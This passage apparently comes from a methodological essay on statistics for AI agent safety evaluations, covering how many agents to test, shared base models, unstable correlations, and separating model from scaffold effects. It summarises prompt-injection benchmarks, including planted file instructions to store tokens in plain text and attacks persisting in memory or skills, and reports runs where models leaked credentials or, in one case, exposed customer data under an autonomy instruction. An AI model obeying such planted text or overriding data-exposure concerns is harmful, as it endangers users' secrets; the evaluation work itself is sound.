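| 10 | 4 points | 4.9 points | ±11 points | ±37 points |
| 40 | 4 points | 2.5 points | ±5 points | ±32 points |

Using about four times as many scenarios halves the measurement error and gains a tenth of a point, whereas doubling the number of systems gains two points. In practice, adding systems gains slightly less than that, because systems tested on the same scenarios share some of the measurement error, and the shared part does not average out.

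The intervals extend more than two standard errors on each side because the evaluator has to estimate the spread from the same few systems. The t-distribution accounts for this with a multiplier of 2.78 for five systems and 2.26 for ten, compared with 1.96 for a very large panel. With only five systems, the estimate of the spread is imprecise. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15.5 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 9 to 45 points.

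A spread of 15 points is a moderate assumption. Across the models that Wang and colleagues studied, scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points on R-Judge's headline measure, 26 on a test of whether models blackmail or leak in fictional scenarios, and 28.5 on a jailbreak test. Each model's measurement error on these tests was at most 5 points, but this leaves out variation between runs because each model was run only once. With a spread of 26 points and a measurement error of 4, the interval from five systems is ±33 points.

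The last column of the table matters to anyone interested in a particular untested agent. Testing more agents gives a more precise estimate of the average, but the next agent can still lie far from it. In this example, the range for that agent can never be narrower than about ±30 points, however many others are tested.

Some broad claims are about the share of agents, not an average score. If an evaluator breaks into all five agents in a panel and concludes that agents are vulnerable, up to 45% of agents could still resist the attack. This limit comes from the formula for tests with no failures, with resistant agents in place of failures. If the evaluator breaks into all ten agents in a panel of ten, the limit is 26%.

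The error shrinks when the population is small and the evaluator tests much of it. If the claim covers only the 30 agents in the Index, the system variance in the formula is multiplied by 1 − k/30. Five random agents then give a standard error of 6.4 points, and ten give 4.1. If the evaluator tests all 30, only measurement error remains, at about 0.7 points. An evaluator with the budget for five agents could therefore make a precise claim about the Index's browser and device agents by testing all five of them, but could make only a rough claim about the whole Index.

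### Systems that share a base model

A panel of 12 agent systems may consist of three base models in four scaffolds each. Systems with the same model tend to have similar scores, so the design effect applies to them as it does to reruns of one scenario. With m systems per model and a correlation ρ between systems that share one, the panel is worth

effective number of systems = k/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For ρ = 0.5, the 12 systems have an effective sample size of 12/2.5, or about five. Adding scaffolds to the same three models cannot raise the effective sample size above 3/0.5 = 6.

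With the same spread and measurement error as before, the standard error is 7.1 points, close to that for five systems on five unrelated models. But the interval is much wider, at about ±30 points against ±19. The evaluator has only three models from which to estimate how much models differ, and the t-multiplier for three is 4.30.

If the claim is only about agents that run on these three models, the models are fixed effects and the standard error falls to about 3.2 points. Such a claim can still cover much of the market, because a few model families power most deployed agents. Staufer and colleagues note that this concentration may make evaluation easier for this reason.

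The claim must name model versions, though, because models in the same family can differ in safety. Wang and colleagues scored models on AgentHarm from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer models. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.78, and Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size, scored 0.39. Six OpenAI models ranged from 0.31 to 0.77.

Models from one developer still resemble each other more than models from different developers. After adjusting for knowledge-test scores, Wang and colleagues found effect sizes for the developer of 0.34 on the blackmail and leaking test and 0.57 on the jailbreak test, on a scale where 1 would mean that the developer accounts for all remaining differences in rank. These describe one set of models and are only a rough guide to ρ. If ρ were 0.4 within developers, their panel of 22 models, six of them from OpenAI, would be worth about 11 independent ones. (For groups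 of unequal size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by k, here 74/22 or about 3.4.)

### A correlation among seven models

Some claims are about how two properties are related across agents, for example that agents which are good at one kind of safety are bad at another. The sample size for these claims is again the number of agents, no matter how many test cases each agent faced.

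Early in their audit, Wang and colleagues found a relationship that disappeared in a larger sample. They compared the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly called harmless with its safety on AgentHarm. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Among seven models the correlation was −0.64, so models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more likely to do harm. Among 18 models it was +0.02.

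A confidence interval would have shown how weak the first result was. Correlations cannot go beyond ±1, so their errors are lopsided, and the usual method first converts the correlation r to a scale where the errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For r = −0.64, z is −0.76. With seven models, the standard error is 1/√(7 − 3) = 0.5, so the 95% interval for z runs from −1.74 to 0.22. This converts to a correlation between −0.94 and +0.22, though a rank correlation strictly needs a slightly wider interval. The results from the seven models are therefore compatible with anything from an almost perfect reversal to a weak positive relationship. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about one time in seven.

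Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was 0.5 or stronger in either direction, about as often as chance alone would produce. The correlation was unstable because there were so few models. More test items would not have helped, since each benchmark's ranking of the models hardly changed when they resampled the items.

Eighteen models are also too few to settle the question. The same formula gives an interval of −0.45 to +0.48 around the estimate of +0.02. Leaving out one developer at a time gave estimates from −0.22 to +0.39. Wang and colleagues say neither the early correlation nor the later one is stable enough to describe a population, and present their results as a description of the models they tested.

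They also calculated that 18 models give 80% power only for correlations of about 0.62 or stronger. For seven models, the same calculation gives a minimum correlation of 0.89. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 models, as many as there are agents in the whole Index, and detecting 0.3 takes about 85.

Low power also exaggerates the findings that reach significance. With seven models, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least about 0.79. If the true correlation is 0.3, any significant positive result will be more than twice the true value.

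Two other correlations in the audit shrank as the panel grew. The correlation between the same R-Judge measure and a general knowledge test fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. The correlation between that measure and avoiding blackmail or leaks, adjusted for knowledge-test scores, fell from 0.41 on 18 models to 0.23 on 25. Researchers are most likely to follow up on striking early results, and when such a result comes from a small panel, chance has probably inflated it. Some shrinkage is therefore likely even when the relationship is real.

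### Fixed or random agents

A company choosing between two assistants can treat both as fixed effects, because other agents are irrelevant to its decision. The calculation then leaves out the variation across agents, which is usually the largest source of error in a claim about agents in general. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether to treat effects as fixed.

The psychologist Herbert H. Clark described the problem in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Suppose researchers measure how quickly people read nouns and verbs, using a few words of each kind. They check that the result would hold for other people, but not for other words, and then draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the point to Coleman in 1964 and notes that it may apply equally to faces, voices, pictures and logic problems.

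Clark's remedy uses two F statistics, which compare the size of an effect with the variation around it. F₁ uses the variation among people and F₂ the variation among words. The researcher combines them as

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

which is always smaller than either. In a study of agents, scenarios take the place of people and agents take the place of words. Imagine that five browser agents and five chat agents face the same 200 scenarios, and that the difference between the two groups gives an F of 40 across scenarios but only 3 across agents. The combined value is 2.8, and it would have to be about 5.1 to be significant. The 200 scenarios cannot make up for having ten agents.

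Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that testing against only one source of variation can raise the rate of false positives at least tenfold in extreme cases. They also found that Clark's corrected test is very conservative when the words differ little from one another, so it misses real effects.

Later critics thought that researchers were applying the correction too widely. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, set out to correct common misconceptions about Clark's argument. As Schuurman (2011) summarises the criticism, experimenters often match words across conditions, or rotate them so that each word appears in every condition, rather than choosing them at random. This removes most of the bias, and if they do it carefully, the test across people is enough.

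An evaluator can use a similar design to test a defence, running the same agents with and without it so that differences in their overall safety cancel. The relevant spread is then how much the *effect* of the defence varies between agents. If that spread is 5 points and each score has an independent measurement error of 4 points, five agents give an interval of about ±9 points for the average effect, half as wide as the interval for the average ASR. Unlike the critics, an evaluator who wants to generalise to other agents must count the variation in the effect, because a defence may work on these five and fail on others.

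The dispute widened when the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued, in *The generalizability crisis*, that psychologists routinely draw conclusions much broader than their statistics allow. In his reply to a reviewer, *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* (2020), he traces many of the field's problems, including findings that fail to replicate, to researchers who do not treat generalisation as a statistical question. The argument also applies to agents, because an interval that accounts only for variation between scenarios supports no claim about other agents.

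The article drew 38 published commentaries. *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) objects that nobody can define every way to measure a psychological concept, so researchers cannot treat their own measures as a sample from that range. The objection partly applies to agents. Nobody can list every agent that developers might build, so an interval for "all agents" has no clear meaning. But evaluators can list the agents on sale on a given date, as Staufer and colleagues did, and draw a sample from that list. If evaluators cannot say which population their agents represent, it is sensible to name the agents and make a narrower claim.

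*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) raises a different objection. It argues that generalisation comes from theories of what different cases have in common, and that more observations can't replace such theories. Past behaviour is an especially poor guide when people change what they do as they learn. Agents change too, because developers replace the base model and patch the weaknesses that evaluators publish, so even a perfect random sample of the agents of 2025 may provide little information about those of 2026.

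An explanation of why a few agents fail can apply to agents that were never tested. Planted instructions may work because a language model receives its user's request and an attacker's text in the same stream of input. If so, other agents built this way should share the weakness, and agents that keep the two apart should not. An evaluator can test that prediction with only five agents by including some of each design. Estimating how often attacks succeed against the average agent would still require a representative sample.

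*We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) accepts the concern but rejects the pessimism, and recommends gradual steps such as combining studies in a meta-analysis. Combining studies of agents helps only to the extent that they test different systems. Ten studies of the same five famous agents would measure those five very precisely, but the combined sample would still contain only five agents.

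## Separating the base model from the scaffold

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks that carry a safety risk. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code caused harm on 20.9% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenAI's Codex caused harm on 63.6%. These figures are enough to compare the two products. But the products differ in both base model and scaffold, so the effects of model and scaffold are *confounded*, and we can't tell from the figures whether Claude Opus 4.8 is the safer model or Claude Code the safer scaffold.

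### What a score contains

The score of one base model in one scaffold is a sum of five terms:

score = average + model + scaffold + interaction + error

The result for model i in scaffold j is yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ, where μ is the average over all models and scaffolds in the comparison. The model effect αᵢ is the difference between model i's average across all scaffolds and μ, and the scaffold effect βⱼ is the difference between scaffold j's average across all models and μ. The interaction γᵢⱼ is the remaining effect of that pairing, which can arise, for example, when a vendor tunes its scaffold to its own model. The error eᵢⱼ comes from the choice of scenarios and from run-to-run variation.

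If one vendor sells model 1 in scaffold 1 and another sells model 2 in scaffold 2, the gap between their products is

y₁₁ − y₂₂ = (α₁ − α₂) + (β₁ − β₂) + (γ₁₁ − γ₂₂) + error

Testing the two products measures only the total difference between them. Adding scenarios shrinks the error but doesn't separate the effects of the model, the scaffold and their interaction. Adding vendors doesn't separate them either. Seven products, each with its own model and scaffold, give seven scores, but even if there were no interaction, the evaluator would have 13 unknowns: the average, six differences between models and six between scaffolds.

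Hardy and colleagues faced the same problem with scaffolds built for a single benchmark. In the statistical model, the column for such a scaffold is identical to the column for its combination with that benchmark, so the two effects cannot be separated, however much data is collected. The researchers could estimate the two effects separately because one scaffold ran on eight benchmarks.

### Crossed and nested designs

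A *crossed* design runs every model in every scaffold. The smallest version has two of each, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, set as the minimum for dividing credit. The interaction is then a difference between differences:

(y₁₁ − y₁₂) − (y₂₁ − y₂₂)

If the interaction between model and scaffold is zero, changing the scaffold changes both models' scores by the same number of points. In a *nested* design, each scaffold runs only its own set of models, such as three Claude models in Claude Code and three GPT models in Codex. The table shows what an evaluator can learn from each design.

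| Design | What the evaluator can estimate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One product per vendor | Which product scored better | Model, scaffold and interaction |
| Several models in one scaffold | Differences between models in that scaffold | Model effects and interactions with that scaffold |
| One model in several scaffolds | Differences between scaffolds for that model | Scaffold effects and interactions with that model |
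| Nested | Differences between models that share a scaffold | Each scaffold and the models that only it runs |
| Crossed, one score per cell | Average effects of models and scaffolds | Interaction and error |
| Crossed, with repeated runs and results for each scenario | Model, scaffold and interaction | The settings inside each scaffold |

According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), studies that keep the model fixed and swap the whole scaffold run each model-scaffold combination only once or twice, which makes it hard to tell an interaction between the two from random error.

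Public leaderboards mostly lack crossed data, in which several models each run in several scaffolds. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in a single scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran a single model. A statistical model fitted to all runs assigned 38% of the variance in ability to scaffolds. When Bulut kept only the 35 crossed runs, the scaffold share fell to 14%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. For most of the other runs, the split between model and scaffold came mainly from the statistical model's assumptions, because the data contained no comparison that could separate the two.

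### Four models in three scaffolds

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a safety test that includes a complete crossed table. Each of its 128 scenarios combines a harmless user request with an indirect prompt injection. In one, the user asks the agent to set up a search index, and the accompanying file contains instructions to store an access token in plain text and share the index with the whole workspace. In each scenario, the user sends the agent three messages in turn. Bai and colleagues ran every scenario three times, and a model judged whether the attacker's intended outcome had occurred.

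They tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold, and the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran only in OpenClaw. The other four models ran in OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, an open-source assistant from the company Nous Research. Their ASRs, in percent, were:

| Base model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
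| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Average | 55.2 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 43.5 |

The variation among the 12 cells divides into three sums of squares:

1. *Model.* Subtract the overall average from each model's average, square the results, add them up, and multiply by three because each model fills three cells. This gives 3,544.
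2. *Scaffold.* Do the same with the scaffold averages and multiply by four. This gives 995.
3. *Interaction.* From each cell, subtract its model average and its scaffold average and add back the overall average, the method that *Harness-Bench* (2026) also uses. Square the 12 results and add them up. This gives 833.

The total is 5,372, so the model accounts for 66.0% of the variation between cells, the scaffold for 18.5% and the interaction for 15.5%.

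The interaction share also contains some error, but most of the interaction is real for these models and scaffolds. The standard deviation across the three runs of a cell was between 1.6 and 4.5 points, which would contribute only about 23 to the sum of 833. If each cell had used a fresh sample of 128 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.6 between reruns of a scenario, sampling error would contribute about 70.

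These shares describe the 12 cells. A claim about a wider population of models and scaffolds requires *variance components*, which estimate how much each source would contribute if the models and scaffolds were drawn again at random. The averages in the table contain some interaction, which has to be subtracted. The evaluator first divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom (three for models, two for scaffolds, six for the interaction). The model component is then (1,181 − 139)/3 = 348, the scaffold component is (497 − 139)/4 = 90, and the interaction component is 139. The shares become 60%, 16% and 24%. Three scaffolds are too few to show much about scaffolds in general, though, and the data are compatible with no average difference between scaffolds in the population (p = 0.09).

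GLM-5.2 had an attack success rate of 54.7% in the OpenClaw scaffold and 12.6% in the Nanobot scaffold, a difference of 42 points. About 22 of those points are the average difference between the two scaffolds across all four models. The other 20 are specific to GLM-5.2 and reflect an interaction between the model and the scaffold. In one scenario, GLM-5.2 gave away newly issued credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot.

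The ranking of the models also changes with the scaffold. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. Kimi K2.6 was the least safe in all three, though it was practically tied with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Hermes. No scaffold was best for every model, since Nanobot had the lowest ASR with three of them but MiniMax M3 did better in Hermes.

### Three cells as three products

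Suppose now that nobody had run the full table and that three vendors each sold one of these combinations:

- product A, GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, with an ASR of 54.7%;
- product B, Kimi K2.6 in Nanobot, with 55.2%;
- product C, MiniMax M3 in Hermes, with 14.8%.

Products A and B look equally vulnerable because the more vulnerable model, Kimi K2.6, happens to run in the safer scaffold. In the full table, its ASR was 26 points higher than GLM-5.2's in OpenClaw and 43 points higher in Nanobot.

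Product C's ASR is about 40 points lower than B's. If B's vendor switched to C's scaffold and kept its own model, the ASR would rise by 10 points, to 65.6%, and switching to C's model would then lower it by 51. If the vendor changed the model first, the ASR would fall by 28 points, and changing the scaffold would lower it by another 12. So even the full table doesn't give a single value for the scaffold's effect, because that effect depends on the model. A reader with scores for only the three products couldn't see this, and those scores would be as consistent with the model explaining the whole difference as with the scaffold explaining it.

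### Links between products

In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tested seven products on 328 cases. The attacks in these cases leave something behind, for example in an agent's memory or skills, and take effect during a later harmless task. The researchers then kept Claude Code fixed and ran it with six models, including one already tested among the seven products. The attack success rate ranged from 1.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.3% with MiniMax M2.5. These results allow a comparison of the six models in Claude Code, but don't show whether their order would hold in another scaffold.

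Only two models ran in more than one scaffold. GPT-5.6-Sol ran in Codex, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with ASRs of 4.0%, 5.2% and 16.9%, and Kimi K3 ran in Kimi Code and Hermes. Gemini CLI and OpenCode each ran with a model that appears nowhere else, so the study cannot separate these scaffolds' effects from those of their models. It also cannot estimate the interaction between model and scaffold, because no two models ran in the same two scaffolds.

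Zhang, Wang and colleagues also score how early an agent stops an attack, from 0 to 100. They call the 22.9-point difference between GPT-5.6-Sol's scores in Codex (62.3) and Claude Code (39.4) "attributable to the harness alone" and a lower bound on the scaffold's effect. Neither description follows, because the difference includes the interaction between GPT-5.6-Sol and each scaffold, and the effect for a single model can be larger or smaller than the average effect across models.

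A mismatch between model and scaffold is quite plausible here. Some models return a record of their reasoning in encrypted form and can continue that reasoning only if the scaffold sends the record back with the next request. When Feng and colleagues tried GPT-5.5 in a later version of Claude Code, the scaffold passed on readable summaries but dropped all twelve of the encrypted blocks they checked. GPT-5.6-Sol may have done badly in Claude Code for a similar reason. If so, its results would be weak evidence about how safe Claude Code is with Claude.

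### An almost complete grid

Feng and colleagues therefore left out GPT models in Claude Code and Claude models in Codex. They tested 51 of the 55 possible combinations of 11 models and five scaffolds: Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and the simpler Mini-SWE-agent and Pi. Their ASR is the share of tasks on which the agent caused harm in at least one of four runs.

The two products at the start of this section differ by 42.7 points, and most of that difference remains when the scaffold is the same. Three scaffolds ran both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Sol, and the gap between the models was 32.1 points in Mini-SWE-agent, 32.8 in OpenCode and 29.7 in Pi.

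The remaining 11 or so points come from Claude Opus 4.8 doing about six points better in Claude Code than in the shared scaffolds, and GPT-5.6-Sol doing about five points worse in Codex. Running Claude Opus 4.8 in Codex and GPT-5.6-Sol in Claude Code would have shown whether this comes from the scaffolds or from the way each vendor's model and scaffold fit together. The seven models that ran in both scaffolds give some indirect evidence. Their ASR was six points higher in Codex on average, but only 1.5 points higher without GLM-5.3, which reached 77.0% in Codex and no more than 45.5% anywhere else.

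A task counted toward the score for a combination of model and scaffold only if the agent could reliably complete a harmless version of it. This rule is meant to avoid rewarding agents that are safe only because they fail at everything, but it means the combinations are scored on different sets of tasks, from 52% of the 212 tasks for one small model in Claude Code to 99% for GPT-5.6-Sol in Pi. Some of the differences between combinations may come from this selection, especially for the weakest model.

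### A controlled test in a simulated bank

The scaffolds in HarnessRisk, HarnessSafe and V³AST-Bench are real products that differ in many ways, but Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built five scaffolds for a simulated bank and tested each with four open-weight models. One scaffold runs the necessary checks in advance, and the model then makes a single structured decision. Another lets the model call tools step by step. The other three each change one thing about this step-by-step version. In one, the model has to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. In another, it receives a long customer history. In the third, a second copy of the model reviews every action and message.

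All 20 combinations of model and scaffold were tested on the same 156 cases, and a program checked whether the agent had broken a rule or refused something it should have done. Averaged over models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. The gap between a single model's best and worst scaffolds ranged from 1.9 points for deepseek-v4.1-flash to 11.5 for qwen3.8-flash-next. Of the four models, qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules.

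The differences between scaffolds were significant for qwen3.8-flash-next (p < 0.001) but not for deepseek-v4.1-flash (p = 0.92). This contrast alone doesn't show that the scaffold's effect depends on the model, which requires a test of the interaction. That test gave p = 0.07, so Huyut calls the dependence suggestive rather than established.

The same three-way division as for HarnessRisk gives 25% for the model, 33% for the scaffold and 42% for the interaction. Much of the interaction figure is error, because the cells differ by so little. If each cell had a separate sample of 156 cases, chance alone would produce about as much apparent interaction. Huyut's test is more sensitive because all cells share the same cases.

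This design can trace an effect to one part of a scaffold. The share of cases with a rule violation fell from 9.6% to 6.4% when the reviewer was added, and since nothing else changed, the reviewer must be responsible. The result covers four mid-sized models in one imaginary bank.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. On average, the variance between scaffolds for a given model was 7.8 times the variance between models in a given scaffold. The table compares their grid with the safety studies, and its interaction column includes error.

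| Study | Models × scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues (tasks solved) | 3 × 3 | 2.9% | 87.6% | 9.5% |
| Bai and colleagues (ASR) | 4 × 3 | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Feng and colleagues (ASR), all models tested in every scaffold | 7 × 5 | 92.5% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| Feng and colleagues (ASR), without the three most vulnerable | 4 × 5 | 52.3% | 17.1% | 30.6% |
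| Huyut (cases handled correctly) | 4 × 5 | 24.6% | 33.3% | 42.1% |

The shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models because their scores were close together on a coding leaderboard. Their scaffolds ranged from a minimal one, without retries or error recovery, to one with self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. Testing similar models in very different scaffolds almost guarantees a large scaffold share. The researchers state that their claim covers only models of comparable ability and that the ratio of 7.8 is not universal.

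Even within Feng and colleagues' single dataset, the share of variation attributed to the model depends heavily on which models are included. Seven models ran in all five scaffolds, including three older Qwen models that caused harm on most tasks in every scaffold. Removing these three lowers the model's share from 92.5% to 52.3%. Removing GLM-5.3 as well raises it to 84%, because much of the remaining variation came from that model's result in Codex.

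Even among models of similar ability, the claim doesn't hold for safety. The four models that Bai and colleagues tested in every scaffold were about equally capable in OpenClaw, where they completed between 94% and 97% of the users' tasks. Their attack success rates still ranged from 31% to 81%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that a crossed experiment with more variance between models than between scaffolds would count against their thesis. By their measure, the variance in the HarnessRisk table is 365 between models and 152 between scaffolds.

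The opposite claim, that only the model matters, is no better supported. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found a negligible average effect of scaffolds, but averages can hide large effects on individual models, as the GLM-5.2 results showed. Comparing the model and scaffold variances can also hide the interaction between model and scaffold. As *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out, the interaction enters both variances, so a large interaction makes model and scaffold look equally important. Reporting all three parts (model, scaffold and interaction), together with the differences in points, is more informative.

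### Settings inside the scaffold

A scaffold effect also combines the effects of many settings. Bai and colleagues ran OpenClaw at its lowest thinking setting and left the other settings that control the models at their defaults. OpenClaw had the highest average ASR, but the table doesn't separate the effect of its software from the effect of having the models think less. They warn that their comparisons concern deployed configurations, not the effect of the scaffold alone.

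The scaffolds used by Feng and colleagues also had different reasoning settings. Claude Code set reasoning effort to high, Codex set it to medium for GPT-5.5 and low for GPT-5.6-Sol, and Pi did not set it. In an extra test of Claude Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent, the share of harmful runs fell from 27% to 23% when thinking was increased, but the temperature also changed.

Permissions are harder to equalise, because products implement them differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues put all seven scaffolds in their most permissive automatic mode, which gave Codex full access to the system. In Gemini CLI, the evaluators blocked network tools throughout and allowed shell commands in only two of 690 stages. Feng and colleagues switched off the approval checks in both Claude Code and Codex, so their results don't describe either product with its safeguards on.

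Even the wording of a system prompt may matter. Codex's prompt instructs the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the request. In one run, Kimi K3 recognised that a change would expose customer data and considered pausing, but went ahead because of the scaffold's instruction to work autonomously. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. To find out which setting is responsible, an evaluator has to change one at a time, as Huyut did.

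Bulut notes that the interaction term for a particular model-scaffold pair combines genuine interaction with run-to-run variation and anything the labels leave out, such as the scaffold version or the number of attempts allowed. The term is also sensitive to faulty data. Two broken result files, in which a model appeared to fail nearly every task, would have made the pair's variance more than five times as large.

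### When the score of the pair is enough

People who use a finished product never run the model without its scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this as a description of deployment, and Huyut goes further, arguing that banks should validate the pair instead of the model. Someone choosing between two products as they are sold today needs only the score of each pair. For that choice, a fair test of the finished products is better than an estimate of the average model effect, which doesn't describe any product they can buy.

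The test has to use the same model, scaffold and settings as the deployed agent, on similar work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 configurations on capability benchmarks and found that the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models varied by benchmark. After an update to the model or the scaffold, the old score may no longer apply.

Some people need to know how the model and the scaffold each affect safety. A company that builds its own assistant needs to know whether a safer model would help in the scaffold it already has. A developer who calls a model safe is making a claim about how it will behave in scaffolds that other companies will write. When a product does badly, its vendor needs to know whether to fix the model, the scaffold, or both.

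Evaluators can predict the ability of an untested model-scaffold pair fairly well by estimating the model and scaffold effects separately and adding them. When Bulut predicted runs whose model and scaffold had both appeared in other runs, the average error was 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal. Model effects estimated from other scaffolds also correlated at 0.95 with results in a common reference scaffold, across 25 models. Running every new model in one such scaffold allows evaluators to compare models with relatively few runs, and a crossed design can also use fewer runs if it tests only some of the model-scaffold pairs.

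The safety results in HarnessRisk are less predictable. If an evaluator predicted each cell of the table by adding the model and scaffold effects from the other eleven, the predictions would be off by 14 points on average. For GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, the predicted ASR would be 29%, but the measured rate was 54.7%. A company therefore still has to test a new combination of model and scaffold before deploying it.

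## How scaffolds and scorers change what is measured

When a score changes with the scaffold, the agent may have behaved differently, or the scaffold may have changed the test. Some scaffolds rewrite a question before the model sees it, and others do the hard part of a task. Scoring methods also add errors. Testing more scenarios or more agents does not remove any of these problems.

### Four ways of asking the same questions

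In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras preregistered the experiment, publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. The questions came from four sources:

- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions about people that test for social stereotypes;
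- TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions;
- 500 multiple-choice questions on *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear;
- XSTest and OR-Bench, with 125 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should answer.

The sycophancy questions that Gringras first registered turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras registered a new set and kept the old one as a control.

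The ReAct scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and calling tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers.

Gringras excluded about 2,700 answers, mostly sycophancy answers that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and analysed the remaining 60,112. The share of safe answers was 75.9% when the models answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The table shows the changes from direct answers in percentage points.

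| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All questions | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The map-reduce loss is 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. ReAct and the critic pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points when their results are averaged over four quite different benchmarks, but only four of their eight separate results pass. In the average, the critic's loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA largely cancel out. The map-reduce loss also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted, and would be about 5 points if each counted equally.

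Averages over models can hide even more. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The scaffolds were much simpler than the products in the previous section. ReAct's only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the question itself, and the model never called a tool in three quarters of the ReAct runs whose steps were logged. Nobody attacked the agents, and they had no email to send or files to delete. The equivalence result therefore provides little evidence about assistants such as OpenClaw. Gringras also built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded from the analysis, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points.

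### How splitting a question removes the answer options

Consider a BBQ question with three options: Robert, Margaret and "not answerable". In the map-reduce scaffold, it goes through three steps:

1. The model reads the whole question and splits it into sub-questions, such as what the passage says about each person.
2. Separate calls to the same model, the *workers*, each answer one sub-question. They see neither the original question nor the options.
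3. A final call receives the workers' answers together with the original question and options, and chooses an option.

The workers aren't told that "not answerable" is a possible answer. If one of them gives a name, the final call may accept it.

Gringras recorded the text passed to each step in 150 map-reduce runs, some of them on questions without answer options. Answer options appeared in 75 inputs to the splitting step and 75 inputs to the final call, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers.

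Gringras tested how much this mattered by adding the options to every worker's prompt and running five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
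| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The recovery ranged from 91% for Opus to 0% for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the instruction may account for some of the recovery. Longer reasoning does not explain the loss, because scores changed by only −0.4 to +5.5 points when Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question.

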